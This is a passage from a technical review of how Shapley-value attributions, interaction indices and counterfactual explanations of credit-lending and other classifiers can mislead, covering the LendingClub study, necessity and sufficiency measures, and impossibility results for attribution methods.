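The three-way rule makes little sense as a lending policy, since an applicant with high debt could get the loan by missing some payments. The example depends on this oddity. If bad evidence can never help an applicant, every effect in such a table is 0 or more, so the effects can average 0 only if all of them are 0. Under such a rule, with the spotless applicant as baseline, an attribution of 0 for the decision does mean that the feature makes no difference. The "or" and "and" rules are both ordinary, so the confusion between them is the more serious problem for lending.

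### What the average leaves out

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) splits a SHAP value into levels according to how many features are already present when the feature joins. Doing this for the three rules shows where they differ:

| Rule and feature | Joins first | Joins second | Joins last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or", high debt | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "And", high debt | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
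| Three-way, high debt | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three-way, short credit history | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

When a feature joins last, the applicant's other features are already in place. The "joins last" column therefore shows what would happen if we removed only that feature, as a counterfactual with a single change does. The other columns describe people with fewer problems than this applicant. Every column has the same weight, so with 12 features the applicant's actual situation would make up only one twelfth of the average.

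### The LendingClub study

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same ambiguity in data from LendingClub, a platform where private investors funded personal loans. They used 71,938 loans, all with a 13% interest rate and a three-year term. A logistic regression, trained on 70% of these, estimated the probability of default from a weighted sum of 12 features. They then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above 23%, and explained four of its refusals. Both kinds of explanation replaced missing features with their averages, and the SHAP values were for the decision, not the score.

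The loan amount had the largest attribution in all four cases. Loans 1 and 4 shared their most important features, yet Loan 1 had 6 counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15. The only explanation on both lists was that the loan amount was above average. With an average income, Loan 4 would have been approved, but Loan 1 would still have needed another change, such as a credit history of average length.

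The counts of 6 and 15 make the two loans look more different than they are. Two of the 12 features are the upper and lower ends of the applicant's range on FICO, a common American credit score. The two ends differ from their averages by the same amount in all four loans. Eleven of Loan 4's 15 explanations change one end but not the other. If we treat the range as one feature, Loan 4 has four explanations and Loan 1 has five. The two loans still differ in what a higher income could achieve.

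Fernández-Loría and colleagues also let only the loan amount and income of Loan 4 vary, as if the applicant could ask for less money or report additional income. Each feature got an attribution of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. They then simulated a stricter lender by lowering the threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both changes, but the attributions were still 0.5 each. The two lenders correspond to the "and" rule and the "or" rule.

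Another of their studies comes closer to the three-way rule. A veterans' organisation had to choose which households to ask for donations. One model predicted whether a household would give, another predicted how much, and the system selected the 5% of households with the highest expected donation. For one selected household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision. This is weaker evidence than the constructed rule, because the negative value comes from only one of the two models, and large past gifts may have counted in favour of selection through the other model.

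### Attributions were built to explain scores

SHAP explains a numerical score, as Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) note in *From What Ifs to Insights*, so its defenders can reply that these examples use it for the wrong task. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that we can read the output of a logistic regression as log-odds, a probability or a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues chose the decision, which discards information about how far the applicant is from the threshold.

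For the LendingClub model, a reader who knows the attributions and the applicant's distance from the threshold can work out the counterfactuals by addition. The model's log-odds are a weighted sum, so a feature's attribution on that scale is exactly how much the log-odds fall when we set the feature to its average. Suppose an applicant's log-odds are 0.20 above a lender's 23% threshold, and the loan amount contributes 0.30 and the income 0.25. Setting either feature to its average brings the applicant below the threshold. If a second lender uses the same model with a threshold of 20.5%, which is about 0.15 lower in log-odds, the attributions stay the same, but the applicant is 0.35 above the threshold and needs both changes.

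This no longer works when features interact. In the original loan example, the short credit history has an attribution of 10, but removing it lowers the score by 20. The applicant would need to know the rule, or ask what happens when that feature changes.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the more general reply that attribution and relevance are different measures. It answers that a feature vital to a classification can get 0 while a useless feature gets the largest value, and that such numbers would mislead a decision-maker however they are interpreted. This argument is convincing for attributions of a decision, but less so for attributions of a score, which divide up a quantity a lender may care about, such as the estimated risk.

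### Interaction indices restore part of the information

Another reply is to report numbers for combinations of features as well. The Shapley interaction index gives one to each pair of features i and j:

φij = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is the joint effect of the two features minus their separate effects, and the sum averages this difference over the sets S of other features. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains that a positive value means the features complement each other and a negative value means they are redundant. Under the "or" rule, the bracket for high debt and missed payments is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one alone is enough. Under the "and" rule, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

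| Rule | Debt and payments | Debt and history | Payments and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "And" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The index separates all three rules and shows that the short credit history matters under the three-way rule. But pairs are not always enough. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out that the index is 0 for every pair if the outcome depends on a majority of three features. Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, when it covers single features and pairs, gives each feature the amount it adds to the baseline by itself and assigns the rest of the total to the pairs.

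We can compare the two indices on three more rules, using the applicant with all three problems. Every feature gets an attribution of 1/3 under each rule.

| The lender refuses applicants with | Shapley interaction index, each pair | Shapley-Taylor index, each feature and each pair | Changes that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least two problems | 0 | 0 and 1/3 | removing any two |
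| an odd number of problems | 0 | 1 and −2/3 | removing any one |
| all three problems | 0.5 | 0 and 1/3 | removing any one |

The Shapley interaction index is the same for "at least two" and "an odd number", while the Shapley-Taylor index is the same for "at least two" and "all three". Yet the applicant would have to remove two problems under "at least two" and only one under either of the other rules. *Faith-Shap* (2022) criticises the Shapley-Taylor index for leaving out how a single feature behaves in the presence of others, and proposes another index.

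Adding a number for the set of all three features resolves these cases. The Shapley interaction index for that set is −2, 4 and 1 for the three rules. But the explanation then has seven numbers, one for each applicant other than the baseline, so the lender could just as easily publish the whole table of decisions. For models with more features, even the pairs are a lot to read, since 12 features have 66 pairs. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software package for these indices, warns of information overload and of misreadings from choosing the wrong index. Existing estimators of higher-order interactions also trade speed against accuracy, according to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026).

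*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) shows that the same interaction value can also have opposite causes. Suppose half of all applicants have high debt and, independently, half have missed payments, and we use this population as the baseline. Under the "or" rule, an applicant with both problems has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Under the "and" rule, an applicant with high debt but no missed payments has an interaction of 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The first applicant's debt is redundant because the missed payments are already enough, while the second applicant's clean payment record prevents the debt from having any effect. High debt gets an attribution of 0.125 in both cases, but the payment record gets 0.125 for the first applicant and −0.375 for the second.

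In random forests trained on four real data sets, Oh also looked for such differences, labeling features by whether they act alone or whether other features amplify them, make them redundant, switch them off or reverse them. When two SHAP values from the same data set were within 10% of each other, the labels differed in 45% to 57% of cases. These percentages exclude the majority of features, which had negligible effects or uncertain labels. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its effect was almost independent of the other features in one wine and amplified by them in the other. The labels describe effects on a score, so the ambiguity isn't confined to decisions.

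### Different rules can also share their counterfactuals

A list of counterfactual explanations does not identify the rule either. Removing any one problem reverses the refusal both under the three-way rule and under a rule that refuses only applicants with all three problems, so the two lists are identical. But if an applicant removes both the missed payments and the short credit history, the lender still refuses them under the three-way rule and accepts them under the other.

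*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* studies this problem in general by considering which models would have given the same output and explanation. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other inputs. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Both become informative when the possible models are simpler, for example when tree depth is limited for SHAP, or when there is a limit on how fast the score can change for counterfactuals. However complicated the model is, a correct counterfactual still establishes its decision for the one changed input described.

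### A long list has its own cost

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define counterfactual explanations so that none can contain another, but 12 features still allow up to 924 of them for a single decision. Critics argue that people prefer one simple explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues answer that we can rank the explanations and show only the best. They did this in a study of advertising based on the pages people had liked on Facebook, where the shortest explanations often named obscure pages. When they changed the search to favor popular pages, one user's explanation went from two little-known pages to four that included Pink Floyd and American Idol.

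Whoever ranks the counterfactual explanations can also use the ranking to hide something. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Changing only her recorded gender to male would also have been enough. The lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but shows her the one with two.

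Such selection is hard to detect. Hinns and colleagues tested this with census data and a provider who secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked 10 explanations against the stated preference for few changes found nothing wrong, but found 8 violations after checking 100. The search for counterfactuals was also partly random, and in 25 of 100 comparisons the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes, on average, than the unrestricted one.

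A complete list would prevent manipulation through this kind of selection, but it would be longer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests letting people query the model themselves, as often as they need. It acknowledges that this raises privacy concerns and that people may still not recognise which answer is relevant.

### Counterfactuals depend on the replacement values

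The choice of replacement values affects counterfactuals as well as attributions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues repeated the LendingClub analysis with values tailored to each applicant. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression to the applicants the system would approve, then used it to predict a replacement value from the applicant's other 11 features.

| | Loan 1, averages | Loan 1, tailored values | Loan 4, averages | Loan 4, tailored values |
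|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount above replacement value | $16,122 | $123 | $12,372 | $1 |
| Income below replacement value | $9,065 | $32,568 | $15,065 | $32,926 |
| Number of counterfactual explanations | 6 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

With the tailored values, the only explanation for either refusal is that the applicant's income is too low. Previously, the loan amount had been a sufficient explanation for both.

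The predicted loan amounts are probably close to the actual ones because the monthly instalment is one of the predictors. All the loans have the same interest rate and term, so the instalment almost completely determines the loan amount, and the prediction will be close however unusual that amount is. This is a simpler explanation than the one Fernández-Loría and colleagues give, which is that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. The two ends of the FICO range predict each other in the same way, and their differences from the replacement values are 0 for all four loans. A lender could therefore keep the loan amount out of its explanations by including the instalment among the predictors.

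## Are the features with the largest attributions necessary or sufficient?

The largest attribution does not guarantee that a feature was necessary or sufficient for the decision. An applicant who is refused a loan, and learns that the loan amount had the largest attribution, may wrongly assume that it was both. The amount was necessary if a smaller loan would have changed the decision, and sufficient if nothing else in the application could have made up for such a large loan.

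### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and Tan take their definitions from Joseph Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. A feature value is an actual cause of a decision if the decision would depend on it under some setting of the other features. It is a but-for cause if the decision depends on it with the other features at their actual values. In the loan example, the refused applicant's high debt is an actual cause because the decision would depend on it if the applicant had no missed payments. It is not a but-for cause, because the missed payments are enough for a refusal. The applicant's short credit history is neither kind of cause.

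In a realistic model, few feature values are necessary or sufficient without exception, so Mothilal and Tan use degrees:

necessity α = Pr(the decision changes, if feature j takes another value and the others stay the same)

sufficiency β = Pr(the decision stays the same, if feature j keeps its value and the others vary)

Both probabilities depend on which alternative values we allow and how common we assume they are. If the eight possible applicants are equally common, high debt has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The short credit history has a necessity of 0, and its sufficiency is 0.75 only because the lender refuses three quarters of all applicants. If the lender refused only people with both high debt and missed payments, high debt would have the same attribution for the refusal as before, but its necessity would be 1 and its sufficiency 0.5.

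### Which part of a Shapley value measures sufficiency?

Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary feature values, while LIME and SHAP come closer to measuring sufficiency. In their example, a model outputs 1 when 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 is at least 0.5, and both features are 1. LIME and SHAP give x1 most of the credit because its weight is larger. The total is 0.55, and a counterfactual can bring it below 0.5 by lowering only x1, to 0.88, or only x2, to 0.49.

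*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) links SHAP exactly to sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions. If we code the actual decision as 1, the value function v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in S keep their values, which is the sufficiency of S. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the features added before it.

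This average is not the feature's own sufficiency. When the features are independent, two of its terms have a simple meaning:

- If feature i joins first, it adds v({i}) − v(∅), which is its sufficiency β minus the overall rate of that decision.
- If it joins last, it adds 1 − v(N without i), which is the probability that redrawing feature i alone changes the decision.

In a Shapley value, the term for a feature joining last measures necessity. SHAP therefore reflects both necessity and sufficiency, but in a model with many features, a Shapley value consists mostly of cases between the two.

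The word "necessary" also has several meanings in this literature. Watson and colleagues define a factor's necessity as the share of cases with a given decision in which the factor is present. In the loan example, four of the six refused applicants have high debt, so the necessity of high debt is 2/3 by this definition and 0 by the one above. Watson and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that is sufficient for the opposite decision, which corresponds to necessity in Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

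*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity by the model's score. A set of features is sufficient if the score stays close to its actual value when we keep only those features, and necessary if the score falls close to the baseline when we remove them. Removing the short credit history lowers the refused applicant's score from 22 to 2, so that feature is almost necessary for the score, even though removing it doesn't change the decision.

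### The 2021 experiment

Mothilal and Tan used two counterfactual search methods to test the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. One was Wachter and colleagues' method, restarted from random points to find several counterfactuals. The other was DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from one another. The datasets were Adult-Income and LendingClub, with 8 features each, and German-Credit, with 20. For each of 200 test inputs, they asked for between one and eight counterfactuals.

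To measure necessity, they let the search change only one of the top three features and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let everything else change:

sufficiency = share found with all features free − share found with this feature fixed

On German-Credit, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many had one below 30%. When the counterfactual search could change every feature except the top three, it found nearly all the counterfactuals requested. Sufficiency was near zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income, because holding a top feature fixed hardly ever stopped the search from finding counterfactuals.

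LendingClub was different because one feature dominated. The platform assigns each loan one of seven grades, based on the credit score and other factors. The grade had the largest attribution for 98% of the test inputs under LIME and 73% under SHAP. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the success rate fell quickly when more were required. Even on this dataset, sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE.

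The comparison on German-Credit is uneven because it sets one feature against 17. Seventeen features chosen at random would probably also beat any single feature. A fairer test would compare a top feature with one other feature, or the top three with other groups of three. Mothilal and Tan also let all the top features change together. The result still did not reach 100% when they asked for more than one counterfactual, but this test also lacks a comparison group of the same size. They found that features with higher attributions were generally more necessary, which counts in favour of LIME and SHAP. An exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, usually education.

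The counting method also lowers the figures because it includes only distinct counterfactuals. When eight were requested, a yes-or-no feature could reach at most 12.5%, since it has only one other value. A loan grade has six other levels, so it could reach at most 75%.

The sufficiency measure is stricter than β, the quantity it stands in for, because it is based on a search for exceptions, not an estimate of how common they are. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two of the three problems in the loan example. High debt then has a β of 0.75. But a search that holds the debt fixed will find the applicant with no other problem, so the measured sufficiency is 0. The experiment shows that a feature with a large attribution does not guarantee the decision. It is much weaker evidence of how often a decision would stay the same after ordinary changes to the other features.

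### Importance scores counted from counterfactuals

The same searches can also produce importance scores. Mothilal and Tan generate several counterfactuals for an input and score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change it. On LendingClub, where the grade was the dominant feature, these scores agreed well with those from LIME and SHAP. On German-Credit, the scores from DiCE correlated with those from both methods at below 0.25, and the correlation sometimes turned negative as the number of counterfactuals grew.

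DiCE's two most important features on German-Credit were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support. They ranked highest for 98% of the test inputs, while LIME ranked them 13th and 18th on average. Wachter's method ranked a different feature highest, which LIME ranked 16th. The scores from Wachter's method agreed better with those from LIME and SHAP than with those from DiCE.

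These scores count how often a search changes a feature, which depends on the search as well as the model. The distance measure penalizes some changes less than others, and DiCE's reward for variety spreads the changes over more features. A low correlation with SHAP therefore does not by itself show that SHAP has missed something important.

The differences were larger in a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Its 222 features were 13 measurements from triage (the first assessment of how urgent a case is), 9 demographic features and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. LIME ranked the complaints highest, DiCE the triage measurements, and SHAP the demographic features. The LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated.

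SHAP gave most complaints values close to zero, probably because a patient without a rare complaint matches almost everyone in the baseline. An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model relied mainly on symptoms and treated demographic groups fairly. Either SHAP or DiCE would prompt the auditor to look at the demographic features, although Mothilal and Tan add that some of these may be legitimate medical signals.

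LIME's ranking also didn't match how necessary the features were. Changing its third most important feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level assigned by the triage nurse.

### An irrelevant feature can have the largest attribution

The experiment tested particular models and search programs, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a logical objection that applies even to exact Shapley values. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if we remove any of them. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that for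 every number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no functions for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute attribution.

Their four-feature example is like a warning light that comes on if the system is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors has failed. Currently, the system is on, all three sensors work, and the light is off. The only minimal sufficient reason for the light being off is that all three sensors work, since this keeps it off whether or not the system is on. The switch is therefore irrelevant. If any one sensor failed, the light would come on.

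To find the Shapley values, we treat all 16 combinations as equally likely and calculate the probability that the light is on, given what we know:

| Sensors known to work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch unknown | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Switch known to be on | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| What the switch adds | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to join in each of the four positions, so its attribution is the average of the last row, about 0.17. All four attributions must add up to −3/16, the difference between the light's value when off and its average value. This leaves about −0.12 for each sensor. An engineer who used the largest attribution to find out why the light was off would check the switch, which has no effect in this situation.

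Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four features, leaving out the two that always give the same output. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one input. Counted input by input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in only about 10% of cases and ranks first in about 0.16%. The count also treats every function as equally likely, and most of them look nothing like a lending policy, so the percentages don't measure how often the problem occurs in models that people use.

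### Replies and repaired value functions

One reply is that the sign of an attribution matters. The switch has a positive attribution because being on makes the light more likely than average, while working sensors make the light less likely. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because the switch plays no part in keeping the light off or turning it on. But the attribution correctly describes how the expected output changes as we learn more feature values. Their objection applies most strongly to the common practice of sorting features by absolute attribution and reading the list as the reasons for a decision.

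Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either a guarantor or both a steady job and savings. It refuses someone who has a steady job but no savings or guarantor. The lack of savings and of a guarantor is the minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, so the job is irrelevant to it. If all eight combinations are equally common and approval counts as 1, the Shapley values are 0.08 for the job, −0.29 for the savings and −0.42 for the guarantor. The job's attribution is correctly the smallest in magnitude, but it is not zero. Most people would probably accept that a steady job counted in the applicant's favour.

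NeurIPS rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage people to read the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of the companion article. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to models that output scores. It counts two outputs as the same if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance, then defines relevance as before. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining database query results, responds to these doubts by suggesting other measures derived from the Shapley value.

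Another response is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function, as *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists properties that a repaired value function should have. Two of them are that the attributions should not depend on which numbers label the possible decisions, and that a feature should get 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

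A simple value function with both properties is 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. For the warning light, it gives each sensor 1/3 and the switch 0. For the refused applicant with a steady job, it gives the savings and the guarantor 0.5 each. But like ordinary Shapley values, these attributions are the same under the "or" rule and the "and" rule in the loan example, so the applicant can't use them to work out what to change.

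The repaired scores can also be harder to compute. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* considers a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would settle that question, so it cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP.

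### Sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons and counterfactuals

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) connects minimal sufficient reasons with counterfactuals through the contrastive reason, a minimal set of features that can reverse the decision if we choose suitable new values for them. Every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. In the original loan example, high debt and the missed payments are each a sufficient reason for the refusal. The only contrastive reason is the two together, because the applicant would still be refused if either remained.

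This helps to explain the near-zero sufficiency in the 2021 experiment. If any one of five features could reverse a decision by itself, every sufficient reason has to include all five. The easier it is to find counterfactuals, the larger the sufficient reasons tend to be. Ignatiev and colleagues measured both on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with about 27 features on average:

| Model | Average size of a sufficient reason | Average number of features a counterfactual changes |
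|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Neural networks | 19.7 | 2.1 |

Because sufficient reasons are this large, three features could seldom guarantee a decision, whichever method chose them. The median counterfactual changed only one feature, so a single feature value is often necessary. Low necessity for the top-ranked feature may therefore mean that another feature was necessary and the ranking placed it lower.

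A contrastive reason names the features but not everything an applicant needs to know. Ignatiev and colleagues add the new values and a support, which is a set of features that must stay as they are. The decision then holds whatever happens to the rest. For the applicant with the steady job, this gives two statements:

- "With savings, and as long as you keep your job, you would be approved with or without a guarantor."
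- "With a guarantor, you would be approved whatever your job and savings."

The job is irrelevant by the critics' definition because it appears in no sufficient or contrastive reason for the refusal. But it is in the support of the first statement, and an applicant who saved money but lost the job would still need a guarantor. The job's small positive attribution therefore reflects something real, though we can't tell what from the number alone.

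Finding these counterfactuals took 2.1 seconds on average for tree ensembles. The philosophical definition requires listing all the closest counterfactuals, which exceeded a five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. One prediction had 17,697 closest counterfactuals. Some importance scores count how often counterfactuals change each feature. In the tests on tree ensembles, DiCE changed 2.3 features on average and Wachter's method changed 20.6, so a score based on Wachter's method can give credit to many features that did not need to change.

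### How often attribution methods disagree

Necessity and sufficiency test attributions against an outside standard, but attribution methods also disagree with one another. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and, as Sarpong and Commey report, found median rank correlations below 0.5, even between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients often contradicted one another. Zhou and colleagues found similarly low agreement on DNA models.

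Sarpong and Commey expect some of this disagreement because gradients and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same score, use the same features, and share a value function and baseline. If one method gives different rankings on different runs with identical settings, that method is unstable.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how methods fill in missing features and how they handle interactions between features. Its method looks for groups of inputs on which the explanations agree.

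Approximation can also change how features are ranked. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* compared the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions by decision trees. The software ranked all the features in the right order in 113 cases, or 3.5%. A single swapped pair counts as a failure in this test, but only 15% of the rankings had two or fewer pairs in the wrong order.

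The features with the largest attributions also depend on the choice of model, even when the predictions are the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same input. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of their top three features, but only 8.0% had no top feature in common. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so these differences are not errors.

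The features with the largest attributions can still change the result of an audit. On the Adult-Income data, sex could be among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a tree ensemble, even though both models made the same prediction about the same person. An auditor would then flag possible discrimination only in the logistic regression.

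## Can an explanation predict what happens when an input changes?

People can easily mistake an attribution for advice about what to change. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) gives the example of someone who correctly sees which features contributed most to a prediction, but wrongly concludes that increasing a feature with a negative contribution would improve the outcome. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi also interviewed nine people for the paper about explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Participants often made their own assumptions when an explanation lacked information they wanted.

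Reducing a feature that has a negative attribution can lower the score further, even in a very simple model. Suppose a lender awards 10 points for each year in the current job, and more points make approval more likely. The average applicant has five years. An applicant with two years gets an attribution of 10 × (2 − 5) = −30, but one more year would add 10 points. The attribution is negative because the applicant has fewer years than average. A reader who knows the average can divide −30 by −3 to recover the effect of 10 points per year, but this works only if the score changes at a constant rate.

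### Three rules with the same attribution

Suppose the lender could be using any of three rules, where x is the number of years an applicant has been in their job. The baseline is an applicant who has just started.

| Points for x years in the job | Score at 0 years | Score at 2 years | Attribution at 2 years | Score at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 30x − 10x² | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
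| 20x up to one year, then constant | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With a single feature, completeness means the attribution must equal f(x) − f(x′), the score minus the baseline score. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore each give 20 under all three rules. But one more year in the job would raise the score under the first rule, lower it under the second and leave it unchanged under the third, so a positive attribution does not mean that raising the feature would raise the score.

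A zero attribution also doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Under the second rule, an applicant with three years scores 0, the same as the baseline, so the attribution is 0. With two years, the applicant would have scored 20.

Two models can also give the same scores to an applicant and to similar applicants, yet produce different attributions. If the lender kept the first rule but gave everyone at least 10 points, the attribution at two years would fall from 20 to 10, but the effect of another year would not change.

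Adding more features does not remove the problem. If the lender adds these points to points for income and debt, any method that also satisfies linearity still gives time in the job an attribution of 20.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the score behaves when one feature moves a little from its current value, such as whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether it changes at all.

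They treat this as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the score rises, and the alternative is that it falls. The user can apply any rule to the attributions, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the attribution is negative". Two probabilities measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true.

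Bilodeau and colleagues calculate both for the worst case among all the models the user considers possible. A perfect rule would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule based on it,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

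The two can therefore never add up to more than 1, which the user could already achieve by guessing.

For any attribution φ, the proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but both have that attribution. Completeness requires each model's average baseline score to be f(x) − φ. Whatever a model does near the applicant, it can reach this average by sloping steeply enough up or down further away. We can therefore build one model that rises near the applicant and one that falls, with the same φ. Since the user sees the same number both times, any rule that is likely to be right about one model is equally likely to be wrong about the other.

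This construction requires a feature that can take a range of values and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. The proof covers integrated gradients and SHAP with the interventional average. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional expectation but have not proved one.

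SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its attributions. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their criticism to a 2021 study of cancer trials published in *Nature*. The researchers in that study examined which eligibility criteria a trial could drop without changing its hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survive with the treatment. They concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because its proof needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial can only apply a criterion or drop it. The inference is still unsafe, as the three-way loan rule shows. The short credit history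 had a Shapley value of 0 for the refusal because its effects cancelled out, yet removing it would have reversed the decision.

### Tests on eight datasets

A worst-case theorem does not show how attributions perform on the models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish) and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points. Average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks.

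They then took 20 test examples per network and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They tried to predict the first result from the signed attribution and the second from its size, using 40 cut-offs.

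SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular data. These three methods depend only on the model's behavior near the input, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of that input. On images, none of the methods was clearly better than guessing.

The results for the first question are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test used the signed attribution without adjusting for the baseline. In the job example, this would give the wrong direction for everyone with less than the average time in the job, even though the model is a straight line. A user who divided the attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline would have got every answer right. The sign problem probably also explains why integrated gradients did better with each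 feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No applicant is below the minimum, so the sign of the attribution usually matches the direction of the effect. The second question does not have this problem, but SHAP and integrated gradients were mostly close to guessing there too.

The image results may partly reflect how little a single pixel affects the output. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. Later, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of features inside one language model with the measured effects of changing those features. Most of the associations were not statistically reliable.

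### How common are the failures?

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an error rate for a class of models too simple for their theorem to cover. One example is the class f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For the input x = 1, with baseline inputs of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the attribution is 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of about 31% of these models.

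The general result is that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for models of this kind. The proof assumes that the baseline inputs average 0, but the published statement omits this condition. If every baseline input is 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models, because the baseline is then close to the input and the curve can bend only slightly between them.

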